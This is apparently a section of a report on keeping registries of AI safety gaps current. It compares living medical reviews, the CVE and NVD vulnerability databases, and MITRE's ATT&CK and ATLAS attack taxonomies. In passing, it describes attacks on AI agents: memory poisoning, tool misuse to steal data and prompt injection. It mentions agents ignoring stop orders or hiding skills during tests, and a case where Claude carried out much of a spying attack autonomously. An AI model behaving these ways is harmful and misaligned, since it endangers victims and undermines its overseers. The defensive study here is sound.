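Natarajan and colleagues list other reasons to retire a living review, such as a long period without important new studies, a loss of clinical interest, or the end of funding. A living review is worth starting when the question matters for decisions, the evidence is uncertain, and more studies are on the way. Many evaluation gaps would meet these conditions, but a mathematical problem with a computer-checked proof would not.

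A conventional significance test has a 5% chance of finding an effect where none exists, and a review team that repeats the test after every new trial raises its overall chance of a false positive. Several methods correct for this, mostly by requiring stronger evidence in early analyses. A registry maintainer who reopens an evaluation gap whenever a new result crosses a fixed threshold would have the same problem.

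The monthly workload varied widely across the pilot reviews that Natarajan and colleagues describe. Teams had between 3 and 300 new records to screen, and individual authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours. A sponsor would find it hard to budget for a living registry before running trial searches for a few months.

### How many living reviews stayed alive

The COVID-19 pandemic was the largest test of living systematic reviews. In *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023) counted 97 living reviews on the disease by November 2022.

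*The life and death of living systematic reviews* (Akl, El Khoury and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 76 living reviews on all subjects up to April 2021. Half had at most two versions, including the original. When teams did publish updates, the median interval was only 12% longer than planned. But of the 19 reviews that had a planned interval and at least one update, eight had since gone more than three times that interval without another. These 19 exclude reviews that were never updated, so the record for all reviews with a planned interval is probably worse. None of the 76 carried a notice that it had been retired, so readers could not tell whether a review was late or abandoned.

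*Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined the 25 living reviews on COVID-19 that Cochrane had published by June 2023. Thirteen received no updates, eight received one, and only four received more than one. Six reviews were scheduled for updates every four to six months, and one kept to that schedule.

De Silva and colleagues also looked for trials missing from the reviews. They took 16 reviews of treatment or prevention that were still labelled "living" and compared their contents with a list of trials that an Australian team maintained for its own guidelines. Of 241 relevant trials, the reviews had dealt with 118 and listed four as awaiting assessment. The other 119, with more than 36,000 participants in total, were missing. Including them would not necessarily have changed any conclusion, and the review authors interviewed generally thought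 their conclusions still held.

Some of the delay came after authors had finished their work, and 49 of the 119 missing trials came out while a finished review was waiting for publication. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later. De Silva and colleagues interviewed six authors, who cited the end of funding, clinicians' return to their normal jobs, and the burden of screening search results. Several were also frustrated that the Cochrane Library gave them no easy way to report a review's status. One said, "We do not need further updates, but there is no way to show that."

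Some teams kept updating their reviews. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes a Cochrane review with monthly searches and three full updates in two years. The Pan American Health Organization, the regional office of the World Health Organization, updated its review of COVID-19 treatments 48 times. Natarajan and colleagues report that it grew from 44 studies in April 2020 to 924 randomised trials. Keeping such a review is part of a public health agency's work, much as the longest-lived biological databases were part of their institutions' main work. But with so few successes, it is hard to separate the effect of the host institution from that of an unusually committed team.

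### How surveys of AI research are updated

Most surveys of AI research appear on arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Authors can post a new version at any time and describe the changes in a comments field. The address stays the same and the old versions remain available. This solves the problem that frustrated the Cochrane authors, because researchers with a survey on arXiv can announce that it is current or that they have stopped updating it. But arXiv does not require them to set a schedule or trigger for updates, or to say when they stop, so a survey with only one version might be complete, neglected or new.

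Other teams, like Arb Research, publish yearly editions, each of which starts to age as soon as the team stops collecting papers.

On 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section announced that it would post review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. It wanted to reduce the large number of such papers, which AI tools had made quick to write. The rule probably keeps out many poor surveys, but it also lengthens the gap between a survey's last search and its publication. Much of the early ageing of medical reviews happened during that gap. A team can avoid the wait by publishing on its own website, but fewer people may find the survey there.

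Nobody seems to have measured how long AI surveys stay correct, as Shojania and colleagues did for medical reviews. AI surveys probably go out of date sooner, because a clinical trial has to recruit patients and follow them, often for years, while an AI laboratory can run a new test on a new model in days. A quarter of a list of hard mathematical problems can be solved in under three months, so the medical median of 5.5 years is a poor guide to how often a maintainer should check for changes. The COVID-19 reviews are a better comparison for speed, and most of their teams could not keep up.

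## CVE and the National Vulnerability Database: funding and overload

Several researchers who wrote the COVID-19 reviews said they didn't update them because their funding had ended. The two best-known databases of software flaws, CVE and the National Vulnerability Database, have paid staff and government money, and security teams worldwide depend on them. Even so, CVE nearly lost its funding in April 2025, and the National Vulnerability Database has had a backlog since early 2024 that its staff haven't been able to clear.

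### How the two databases work

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could exploit. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which began in 1999, gives each publicly known vulnerability a number. CVE-2024-43573, for example, is a bug in Windows that Microsoft fixed in 2024. The number lets people match a researcher's report to the vendor's patch and to an alert from their scanning software, even if all three describe the flaw differently. A former director of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, compared CVE to the Dewey Decimal System that libraries use to classify books (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025).

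CISA pays for CVE, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs it. MITRE authorises other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, to issue CVE numbers. These authorities include software companies, national agencies and platforms that pay people to report bugs. There were more than 460 of them in September 2025 (CISA, 2025) and more than 530 by August 2026 (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). A board with members from companies and government agencies advises the program, but MITRE makes the final decisions.

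This arrangement spreads intake over hundreds of organisations. It also partly avoids the free rider problem, because customers already expect software companies to document flaws in their own products. But the quality of the records is uneven, since each authority writes its own.

A bare CVE record may contain little more than a short description. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, automatically takes in each new record within about an hour of publication, as Edwards reports in *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization* (2026). NIST's analysts then enrich the record by adding details such as a severity score and a standardised list of affected products. A company's software can use these details to match records against the products the company has installed and put the most serious matches first, which someone would otherwise have to do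 by reading the records.

Enrichment is slow because the source material is poor. In *VDB Woes*, Jericho (2026) draws on experience collecting vulnerabilities since 1993, for an open-source project and for commercial products. A database team has to handle everything from a one-line demonstration of a flaw to a 40-page academic paper on cryptography, and to recognise typos, missing conditions and entirely false reports. People who can do this rarely want to work on a database. Jericho also describes arguments over whether a single report covers one vulnerability or several. Some of these arguments occupied half the team for days or weeks.

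### The funding crisis of April 2025

On 15 April 2025 Yosry Barsoum, a vice president of MITRE, warned the CVE board in a letter that MITRE's contract to run CVE and several related programs would expire the next day. The letter soon leaked. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that the CVE website would stay up but would get no new vulnerability records after 16 April. According to CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*, the website would eventually have gone offline, leaving the old records on the code-sharing site GitHub.

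That night CISA used an option in the existing contract to extend it by 11 months, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*. The contract allowed extensions up to March 2026. Several people close to the program told KrebsOnSecurity that its budget had been uncertain until the last minute in the past too. Some board members announced a non-profit CVE Foundation, which they hoped would end the program's dependence on one government.

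The cost of CVE is hard to establish. KrebsOnSecurity, citing public spending records, reported an award of about $40 million for the previous year, while CADE gives the contract's value as $57.8 million. Neither figure is the cost of CVE alone, because the contract also pays for related programs, and the two figures may cover different periods.

The extension moved the deadline to March 2026. On 21 January, the CVE Board (2026) heard that there was "no funding cliff in March" and that operations and planning extended well beyond that month. At the same meeting, one member again asked to see MITRE's contract with CISA, and the program's secretariat again said it could not provide it.

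In March, CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, understood that CVE now had a protected place in CISA's budget, after previously competing with other projects for leftover funds. A source close to the program called the agreement "a mystery contract with a mystery number". MITRE declined the board member's requests, citing legal protections, and a freedom of information request for the contract had gone unanswered.

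CISA's acting director called the program "fully funded", and in August another CISA official again described its finances as sound. These assurances are probably true, since CVE kept running through 2026. But without knowing the funding's amount or end date, users can't tell when the next deadline falls or what MITRE has promised to deliver. Even a protected place in CISA's budget depends on the state of the agency, and CSO Online noted that CISA had lost money and staff and had gone more than a year without a Senate-confirmed director.

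The secrecy makes it harder to plan for a lapse. In April 2025 the board had one day's notice. The sponsor of a smaller registry could easily avoid this by publishing the date its funding ends, so that users have time to copy the entries or find another sponsor.

### The backlog at NVD

NVD has its own budget at NIST, and its problems began a year before CVE's funding scare. In 2024, NIST temporarily stopped enriching records, according to CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract*. A large backlog formed as new records kept arriving. NIST (2026) attributes its failure to clear the backlog partly to the growth in submissions, which it says rose 263% between 2020 and 2025.

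In 2025, 48,171 new CVE records appeared, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST enriched nearly 42,000, which was 45% more than in any earlier year. If every new record needed enrichment, the backlog still grew by about 6,000. At the previous annual high of about 29,000, it would have grown by about 19,000, so NIST's extra work prevented about two-thirds of the growth.

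On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich everything. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a security conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there". Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* sets out the three kinds of record that now take priority:

- vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited
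- vulnerabilities in software that the US federal government uses
- vulnerabilities in critical software as a 2021 executive order defines it, such as operating systems, web browsers and backup software

NVD still lists every other record but labels it "Not Scheduled" for enrichment. NIST also moved all backlogged records from before 1 March 2026 into this category, and may enrich some of them later if it has the resources. None of the backlogged records involved a flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, because NIST had always dealt with those first.

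In the backlog formula, this policy lowers the number of arrivals that count. It also removed the old backlog from the queue without anyone enriching the records. The "Not Scheduled" label is still accurate, and it lets users know that a missing severity score doesn't mean the flaw is harmless. They would learn less from a record left waiting in the queue for two years. The "unassessed" label in the OpenFrontiers collection serves much the same purpose.

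The policy will miss some dangerous flaws. NIST concedes this and lets users request enrichment by email, although Help Net Security pointed out that nobody knew how quickly NIST would respond. The criteria also favour the sponsor's needs. A flaw in software used by many hospitals abroad but by no US agency may get no enrichment unless the software counts as critical or attackers have already exploited the flaw. Any registry with one main sponsor could end up with similar priorities. Publishing the criteria, as NIST did, at least lets other users see where they need to do their own checks.

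Two further changes save time but reduce checking. NIST used to give every vulnerability its own severity score, but it no longer routinely does so when the numbering authority has already supplied one. This avoids some duplicated work but removes an independent score, and a company that scores flaws in its own products has a reason to score them low. NIST also used to reanalyse every enriched record that someone later modified, but now does so only if it knows that the change materially affects the enrichment. This shifts time from old entries to new ones, which in the staleness model raises the share of entries that are out of date.

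### Twice as many records in 2026

The new policy came just before the number of records began to rise much faster. In February 2026 FIRST, an international association of security response teams, had forecast about 50,000 new records for the year. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco had forecast 70,135. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, reported that there were more than 67,000 by 18 September and that the forecasting site CVEForecast.org projected 96,000 by the end of December. The count passed that projection by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 on 13 November, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, while another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning.

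The table applies the backlog formula to these figures. The last row is hypothetical and assumes that NIST kept its old policy of enriching everything and worked at its 2025 pace.

| Period | New records | Enriched | Growth of the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, at the best earlier pace | 48,171 | about 29,000 | about 19,000 |
| 2025, at the actual pace | 48,171 | nearly 42,000 | about 6,000 |
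| 1 January to 13 November 2026, at the 2025 pace | about 100,000 | about 36,000 | about 64,000 |

The rise also became steeper than the average suggests. If the September and November counts are comparable, about 4,000 records a week arrived in between, compared with an average of about 930 a week in 2025. In its best year, NIST processed about 800 a week. Hiring could not plausibly have closed that gap within months.

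Most of the growth probably comes from AI tools that search code for flaws, based on what Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register. This is his estimate, since a CVE record need not state how someone found the flaw. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 records to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Yet Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its models for finding flaws, had helped to uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Other organisations may have published some of these under their own names, but many may have no CVE record yet, in which case a lot more records are to come.

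Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks vulnerabilities and their exploitation, warns that the count has grown partly because more organisations may now issue CVE numbers. But the number of these organisations rose by only about 15% between September 2025 and August 2026, so this is unlikely to explain much of a doubling. Serious vulnerabilities have also increased. In *Disclosed CVEs*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities from notable organisations in June 2026, about 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its Mythos model.

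Attackers exploit only a small fraction of disclosed vulnerabilities. Greig reported in *Google* (2026) that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025. Over the same period, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740. These figures support NIST's decision to triage, since most records can wait without much harm, but nobody knows in advance which ones can't. The researchers also found that attackers were getting better at using AI to study patches and exploit the flaws behind them, which leaves less time to decide which records are urgent.

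The reports have also become harder to check. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub, which had issued more than 7,000 CVE numbers by August, told a conference that inaccurate AI-written reports flooded software maintainers in the first four months of the year. Later models produced mostly valid reports, but their mistakes were more convincing. Checking a report can take so long that a maintainer may find it easier to accept it and change the code. Similarly, better AI submissions won't necessarily make intake less work for a registry of research gaps, because each one may need a closer reading.

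At the same conference, Katie Noble, a CVE board member who leads Intel's response to product flaws, said she did not think the program could keep up. A day earlier, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads vulnerability response at CISA, had said at another conference that it would "find a way to scale". Her team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time and looking for ways to automate some of the sorting.

### The pilot for AI companies

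CISA and MITRE have also tried to get the companies behind the AI models to do more of the checking. In 2026 the CVE Program gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary status as numbering authorities to let them issue CVE numbers for flaws their models find in certain software. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the conditions for the six-month trial, which ends with a formal review.

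Before issuing a CVE number, the AI company must reproduce the flaw, have a human validate it, check for duplicates, and find out whether someone else should issue the number. If the maker of the affected software is a numbering authority, the AI company may not issue one. If the maker's security policy names another authority, the AI company must work with that authority where possible. Otherwise, it tells the maker about the flaw and lets the maker choose an authority. If nobody has published a record after 72 hours, the AI company may do so.

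The pilot also assigns no number to flaws that an attacker could reach only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation. Where feasible, the company should propose a fix as well.

These conditions make whoever produces the submissions do the work of checking them, whereas the AI-written lists of open problems left that work to others. A registry of AI safety gaps could set similar conditions, for example by requiring anyone who submits more than ten gaps a month to show a literature search and a duplicate check for each. However, the companies largely check themselves, and an AI company has a reason to be generous about what counts as a discovery because a long list brings it publicity.

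On 19 August the CVE Board (2026) discussed the pilot's purpose and terminology, duplicate findings, disclosure, and credit for discoveries. It agreed to set up a small group to recommend adjustments or confirm that none were needed. Credit matters because two companies that run similar models on the same code are likely to find the same flaw. An open problem in AI safety could likewise attract several near-identical AI solutions in the same week, and a maintainer would need a rule for whom to credit.

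### The "Quality Era" paper

In its September 2025 strategy, CISA described the previous decade as CVE's "Growth Era" and announced a new focus on trust, responsiveness and data quality. In a September 2026 white paper, *The CVE Program: Establishing a Quality Era Framework*, CISA called the program an "essential public good" and divided quality into four dimensions: the program's governance, who takes part, how well its technical systems work, and what its records contain.

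According to Mascellino, the measures CISA suggested include the speed of governance decisions, the number and diversity of active numbering authorities, the share of records that meet defined quality criteria, and how often records need correction after publication. CISA set no targets or deadlines for any of them.

*CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) collected reactions from people who use the data. Brian Fox of Sonatype, a software security company, welcomed the broad approach but wanted to see better data before believing in a new era. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck pointed out that CISA could already measure many of the suggested quantities but does not publish them. Tom Alrich compared supporting CISA's paper to supporting "the flag, motherhood and apple pie". Alrich complained that a large and growing share of new records contain no machine-readable name for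 the affected software, and that nothing in the paper would change this.

Each critic has a stake, because VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Alrich leads a group that is developing one kind of software name. But anyone can check Alrich's point by counting the records that lack such a name. The missing names also matter for the backlog. When a numbering authority doesn't identify the affected product in a machine-readable form, somebody else has to, and NIST's analysts no longer plan to do this for most records.

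Even basic fields can be wrong on a large scale. In November 2026 MITRE acknowledged that 87% of its own recent CVE records had inaccurate publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). An old system caused the errors, and MITRE plans to retire it in 2027. Recording these times doesn't require understanding the vulnerability, so a shortage of experts can't explain the errors.

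Modification dates can mislead too. In January the CVE board discussed a plan to standardise the format of dates in old records. The dates would keep their meaning, but many records would appear newly modified, so the program warned users beforehand. Someone who judged how well CVE was maintained by the number of records changed that month could have concluded that staff had reviewed thousands of old flaws. A registry can prevent this by storing the date of the last check separately from the date of the last edit, and by letting only a person who has checked the entry update the check date.

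### OSVDB and what money can buy

The Open Source Vulnerability Database (OSVDB) tried to do similar work to CVE and NVD without a government sponsor. It was free, and anyone could contribute. According to Jericho, a handful of volunteers kept it going for a decade. It eventually got commercial support but still had to close as a public service. Jericho says this was because people wanted the data but would not contribute time or money, which is a free rider problem. The users included companies that could easily have afforded to help.

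Commercial owners didn't reliably keep public databases going either. Jericho recounts that SecurityFocus, owned by two large companies in turn, ended its public database after more than a decade, and that the quality of Secunia's declined before its new owner largely shut it down. These are one person's recollections of competitors, and Jericho has worked on commercial databases that sell similar data. Still, of the five databases in Jericho's short history, the two that taxpayers fund have survived as full public services.

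Government money therefore seems to help a database survive, but it has not been enough to keep NVD up to date. In response to a freedom of information request, NIST told Jericho that NVD's budget was about $1.0 million in 2015 and $6.1 million in 2019. NVD had a backlog five years later despite the increase. Jericho argues that CVE and NVD have far more money than most commercial databases and deliver much less.

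The evidence that more funding wouldn't fix the backlog is weaker than it looks, though. The budget figures stop in 2019, well before the backlog began, so they can't show whether NVD had enough money in 2024 or 2025. The more secure funding that CISA arranged in 2026 was for CVE, not for NIST's analysts, and if anything it guaranteed that more records would keep reaching them. The figures do show that submissions can exceed what a team can process even when it raises its output by 45% in a year, and that a sponsor who sets a fixed budget is assuming the number of submissions will stay roughly the same.

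CVE and NVD are also far larger than any registry of AI safety gaps is likely to be. Three hundred submissions a year would be fewer than CVE now gets in a day. One or two specialists could handle that many, provided AI tools did not multiply submissions as they have for software flaws.

Maintainers of a gap registry also have to spend much more of their time rechecking entries than maintainers of CVE records do. A CVE record states that a certain version of a program has a certain flaw, and this stays true after the vendor fixes the flaw in the next version, so most of the work comes at the start. An entry on an unsolved problem becomes false as soon as someone solves the problem. NVD's history is therefore good evidence about backlogs but of little help in working out how to keep thousands of "open" labels correct.

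A smaller registry would also have fewer defenders. CISA extended the CVE contract within hours of a public outcry, because governments and companies worldwide had built their security tools around CVE. If a list of research gaps lost its funding, the loss might bother a few hundred researchers, many of whom would notice only months later.

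## MITRE ATT&amp;CK, MITRE ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy: attack classes kept by institutions

MITRE, which runs CVE for the US government, also maintains two registries of attack classes. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer networks, phones and industrial equipment, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. Both registries are much smaller than CVE, because one attack class can cover thousands of individual flaws. That makes them closer in size to a registry of AI safety gaps.

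### The structure of ATT&CK

In 2010 MITRE set up a research project in which some staff attacked part of MITRE's own network and others tried to detect them. Both sides needed a common list of what real intruders do. According to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the project drew up its first list in 2013 and published it in May 2015, with 96 techniques under nine tactics. ATT&CK now has four levels, which the table illustrates with examples from MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

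| Level | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | Why the attacker does something | To get passwords and other credentials |
| Technique | How the attacker pursues that goal | Copying credentials out of the operating system |
| Sub-technique | A more specific way of doing it | Copying them from LSA Secrets, a protected store in Windows |
| Procedure | What an attacker did in a particular case | Using a Windows scripting tool to get into the process that handles logins and read passwords from its memory |

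MITRE's staff have to decide how specific each entry should be. When a new behaviour turns up, they can create a technique, add a sub-technique or expand an existing entry. Strom and colleagues recommend asking, among other things, whether defenders would have to detect or stop it differently. Process injection, in which an attacker hides malicious code inside a program that is already running, has its own entry with several sub-techniques. SQL injection, a common way of attacking databases through web pages, has no entry of its own, partly because defenders look for its many variants in the same logs and prevent them with the same programming practices.

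A registry of AI safety gaps could use a similar rule and give two evaluation gaps separate entries only if closing them would require different tests.

### The rule about evidence

MITRE adds a technique to ATT&CK only if someone has used it in a real attack. According to its *Contribute* page, MITRE does not accept hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations, or techniques seen only when red teams attack an organisation, with its permission, to test its defences.

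The rule was looser in 2020, when Strom and colleagues still accepted some techniques from published research if attackers seemed likely to adopt them. The FAQ page still describes that practice and lists only two parts of ATT&CK, although MITRE added a third, for industrial control systems, in 2020. So a registry with professional staff can keep its entries current but leave its own instructions out of date.

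Entries stay valid for a long time because each one requires a real attack. MITRE's entry on disabling security tools, *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), cites the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid, in which a group called Sandworm weakened internet security settings. As with a CVE record, later events can't make that false, so nobody has to keep rechecking it.

The drawback is that attackers may use a technique for a long time before MITRE can cite a case, because, as Strom and colleagues note, the vast majority of incidents never become public. ATT&CK added prompt injection in its October 2026 release, according to the Japanese news article *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). ATLAS, which accepts weaker evidence, already had an entry for it by September 2025. ATLAS may have added it sooner partly because it covers only attacks on AI systems.

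A gap registry could not adopt the rule for all its entries, because one of its purposes is to point out missing tests and defences before anyone gets hurt.

### Releases and retired entries

MITRE's staff decide what goes into ATT&CK, but they depend on outsiders for much of the information. Contributors have to search the existing entries first, name the ones they checked, explain how their example differs, and cite evidence. Submitters therefore do part of the duplicate check, as they do in the CVE pilot for AI companies. MITRE says it can't answer every submission and uses many of them to improve existing entries.

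New versions appear every April and October. Version 20 came out on 13 October 2026, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives its size:

| Part of ATT&CK | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise (company networks and cloud services) | 15 | 227 | 479 |
| Mobile | 12 | 78 | 47 |
| Industrial control systems | 12 | 78 | 26 |

Version 20 of ATT&CK has 935 techniques and sub-techniques in total, up from 918 in version 19 less than six months earlier. By comparison, CVE was receiving roughly 4,000 new records a week in the autumn of 2026. ATT&CK's staff do more work than its small net growth suggests, because they also revise old entries and record which attackers use which techniques. Version 20 describes 182 groups of attackers, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns.

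Each release comes with two lists of changes, one written for people and one that software can process. An entry's major version number goes up when its name or scope changes, and its minor number goes up when only the details change. Someone who relies on an entry can therefore tell whether it still covers the same thing without comparing the old and new versions.

When MITRE retires an entry, it revokes the entry if another one replaces it and deprecates it if none does. In version 19, for example, MITRE replaced "Default Credentials" with a sub-technique of the same name under the new technique "Insecure Credentials". A program can follow the link from a revoked entry to its replacement, but a person has to decide what to do about a deprecated one.

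Deprecated entries disappear from the main table on the website but stay in the data files. This proved useful in version 20, when MITRE restored a mobile technique, "Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means", that had last appeared in version 11 (April 2022). A gap registry would likewise need to restore the old entry whenever a closed evaluation gap reopens. MITRE also keeps old versions of the whole website online, as its *Version History* shows.

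### What reorganising costs users

Before April 2026, the largest category in ATT&CK was "Defense Evasion" (TA0005). It combined hiding from security tools, for example by disguising a malicious file as an ordinary one, with switching those tools off. The two call for different responses, since a defender has to search for a hidden intruder but should immediately isolate a machine whose security software has been disabled.

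Version 19 split the category into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) calls one of the release's biggest changes. The split probably made ATT&CK clearer, but many organisations had built their security software around the old categories. In a 2022 survey that MITRE (2026) cites, more than 80% of North American organisations called ATT&CK critical or very important to their security strategy.

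Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for customers of a security product, shows how much work this meant. Elastic updated the detection rules it supplies, but customers have to update the rules they wrote themselves. For each one, they must decide whether it detects hiding or sabotage, or now belongs under another tactic. MITRE also merged technique T1562, "Impair Defenses", into a new technique and renumbered most of its sub-techniques, so customers have to replace references to T1562 and its sub-techniques.

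MITRE made this harder by giving the old number, TA0005, to "Stealth". Alerts stored before the change keep their old label, so a search for TA0005 now returns old alerts about disabled security tools along with new alerts about hiding. A user who compares this year's count with last year's could conclude that attacks had fallen when only the definition had changed. If MITRE had retired the number and issued two new ones, searches for TA0005 would have stopped finding new alerts, but users would have noticed the problem.

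MITRE published a file listing where each technique had gone. In *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, D3 Security points out that most technique numbers did not change, and expects well-organised teams to finish remapping quickly. D3 sells software that it says makes much of the remapping unnecessary, so it has no obvious reason to understate the effort.

Some suppliers fall far behind. In a forum post, *Cortex XDR MITRE ATT&CK v16*, a customer of Palo Alto Networks complained that the company's detection product still seemed to use version 16 after version 19 had come out. The company's threat researchers were already sending the customer reports that used the new categories, which the product did not offer. This is one customer's account, but MITRE also has trouble keeping its own material current. In February, Sundar (2026) announced in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense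 to Function* that a MITRE research centre would spend part of the year updating its security mappings to version 18, but version 19 came out two and a half months later.

The same centre has built tools to reduce the work. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes a tool that lists every difference between any two versions of ATT&CK, and an editor that flags the parts of a user's own work that a new version affects. A person still has to look at each flagged item.

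The split was one of three large changes in 18 months. Version 16 reorganised the cloud platforms, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2024), and version 18 replaced the advice on detection with new kinds of entry, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A new gap registry is easy to reorganise because little depends on it yet, so its maintainer should try to get the categories right early and never give an old number a new meaning.

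### How ATLAS adapts ATT&CK to AI

ATLAS uses the same structure of tactics and techniques for attacks on AI systems. One technique is to poison an AI agent's memory, so that false information or hidden instructions affect what the agent does later. Another is to steal data by getting an agent to misuse one of its tools, such as email.

ATLAS accepts attacks that ATT&CK would reject, but it labels how good the evidence is. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for ATLAS defines three grades:

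- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting
- Demonstrated: a red team or a demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI system
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident

This seems a sensible compromise for a young field, where a registry limited to real incidents would have few entries and miss many foreseeable attacks. The maintainer can also update a technique's grade if a "feasible" technique later turns up in a real attack. A gap registry could grade its evidence in the same way, separating demonstrated gaps from suspected ones.

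For years ATLAS changed at irregular intervals. Its update page lists updates in 18 of the months between June 2021 and October 2025, but in only one between April 2024 and February 2025. In 2024 MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the research centre that made the mapping tools, started a project called Secure AI to let its member companies help expand ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists 16 contributing companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Siemens, Verizon Business and five banks.

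By the end of this phase in April 2026, the project had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. ATLAS had 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives figures for early 2026 that add up to 140. The team also moved ATLAS to monthly releases and set up a better process for outsiders to submit material.

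Monthly releases can still be too slow when a new kind of AI product becomes popular within weeks, so the project also produced the first ATLAS "rapid response report", meant to analyse a major incident quickly and advise defenders before the next full update. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that acts without constant supervision. It matched possible attacks to ATLAS techniques and looked for steps that many of them depended on. Blocking one such step can stop several attacks.

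A registry could release more often without multiplying the remapping work that version 19 caused. Adding an entry rarely breaks anything that users have built, whereas moving or renaming one often does, so the registry could add entries every month and reorganise once a year on an announced date. Entries in ATLAS do sometimes need new names. In September 2025 MITRE changed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", which fits how people now build AI systems.

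ATLAS records what attackers do or could do, but not which problems remain unsolved, so it is still not a registry of AI safety gaps. A funder couldn't use it to find where research is most needed. Its entry on prompt injection can list mitigations without including whether any of them works well enough or what researchers would need to find out to improve them. If someone found a complete defence, the "realized" grade would still be correct, since the attacks did happen.

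Many safety problems also involve no attacker, such as an AI agent ignoring an order to stop, or recognising a test and hiding a dangerous skill. A gap registry could take well-documented attack classes from ATLAS, but its maintainer would have to add the status of each defence and find all the other gaps separately.

### NIST's dated editions

NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, also publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, in editions dated 2023 and 2025. The taxonomy is based on a survey of the research literature and sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It also discusses open challenges in defending against the attacks, and in that respect it is closer to a gap registry than ATLAS is.

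Like other surveys, each edition stays unchanged until the next one appears, and no entry has its own status or date of last check. Fixed editions also spare readers from having to keep adapting their work to small changes.

Updating every two years is probably often enough for the broadest classes of attack. Attackers were corrupting training data long before chatbots, for example, and the idea has not changed much. Two years is too long for attacks on AI agents, for which ATLAS gained 15 techniques and sub-techniques in one month. A gap registry could fix its main categories for a year or two at a time and update the entries within them every month.

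### A test of coverage: 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, partly tests how much of attackers' activity ATT&CK covers. The researchers examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques involved. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK.

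This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques. About 67% of the accounts had used AI to write malware, but only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, how much the AI model could help, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

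Every observation fitted an ATT&CK category, but the number of techniques an attacker used correlated only weakly with risk (0.27). The clearest example is GTG-1002, a spying operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. It received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Its operators had connected Claude to hacking tools and let it carry out much of the attack on its own, including deciding what to probe next inside the victims' networks.

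ATT&CK had a number for each of those steps, but none for an AI agent that chooses and links them without human direction. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for this, and Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) confirms that the company is discussing the idea with MITRE.

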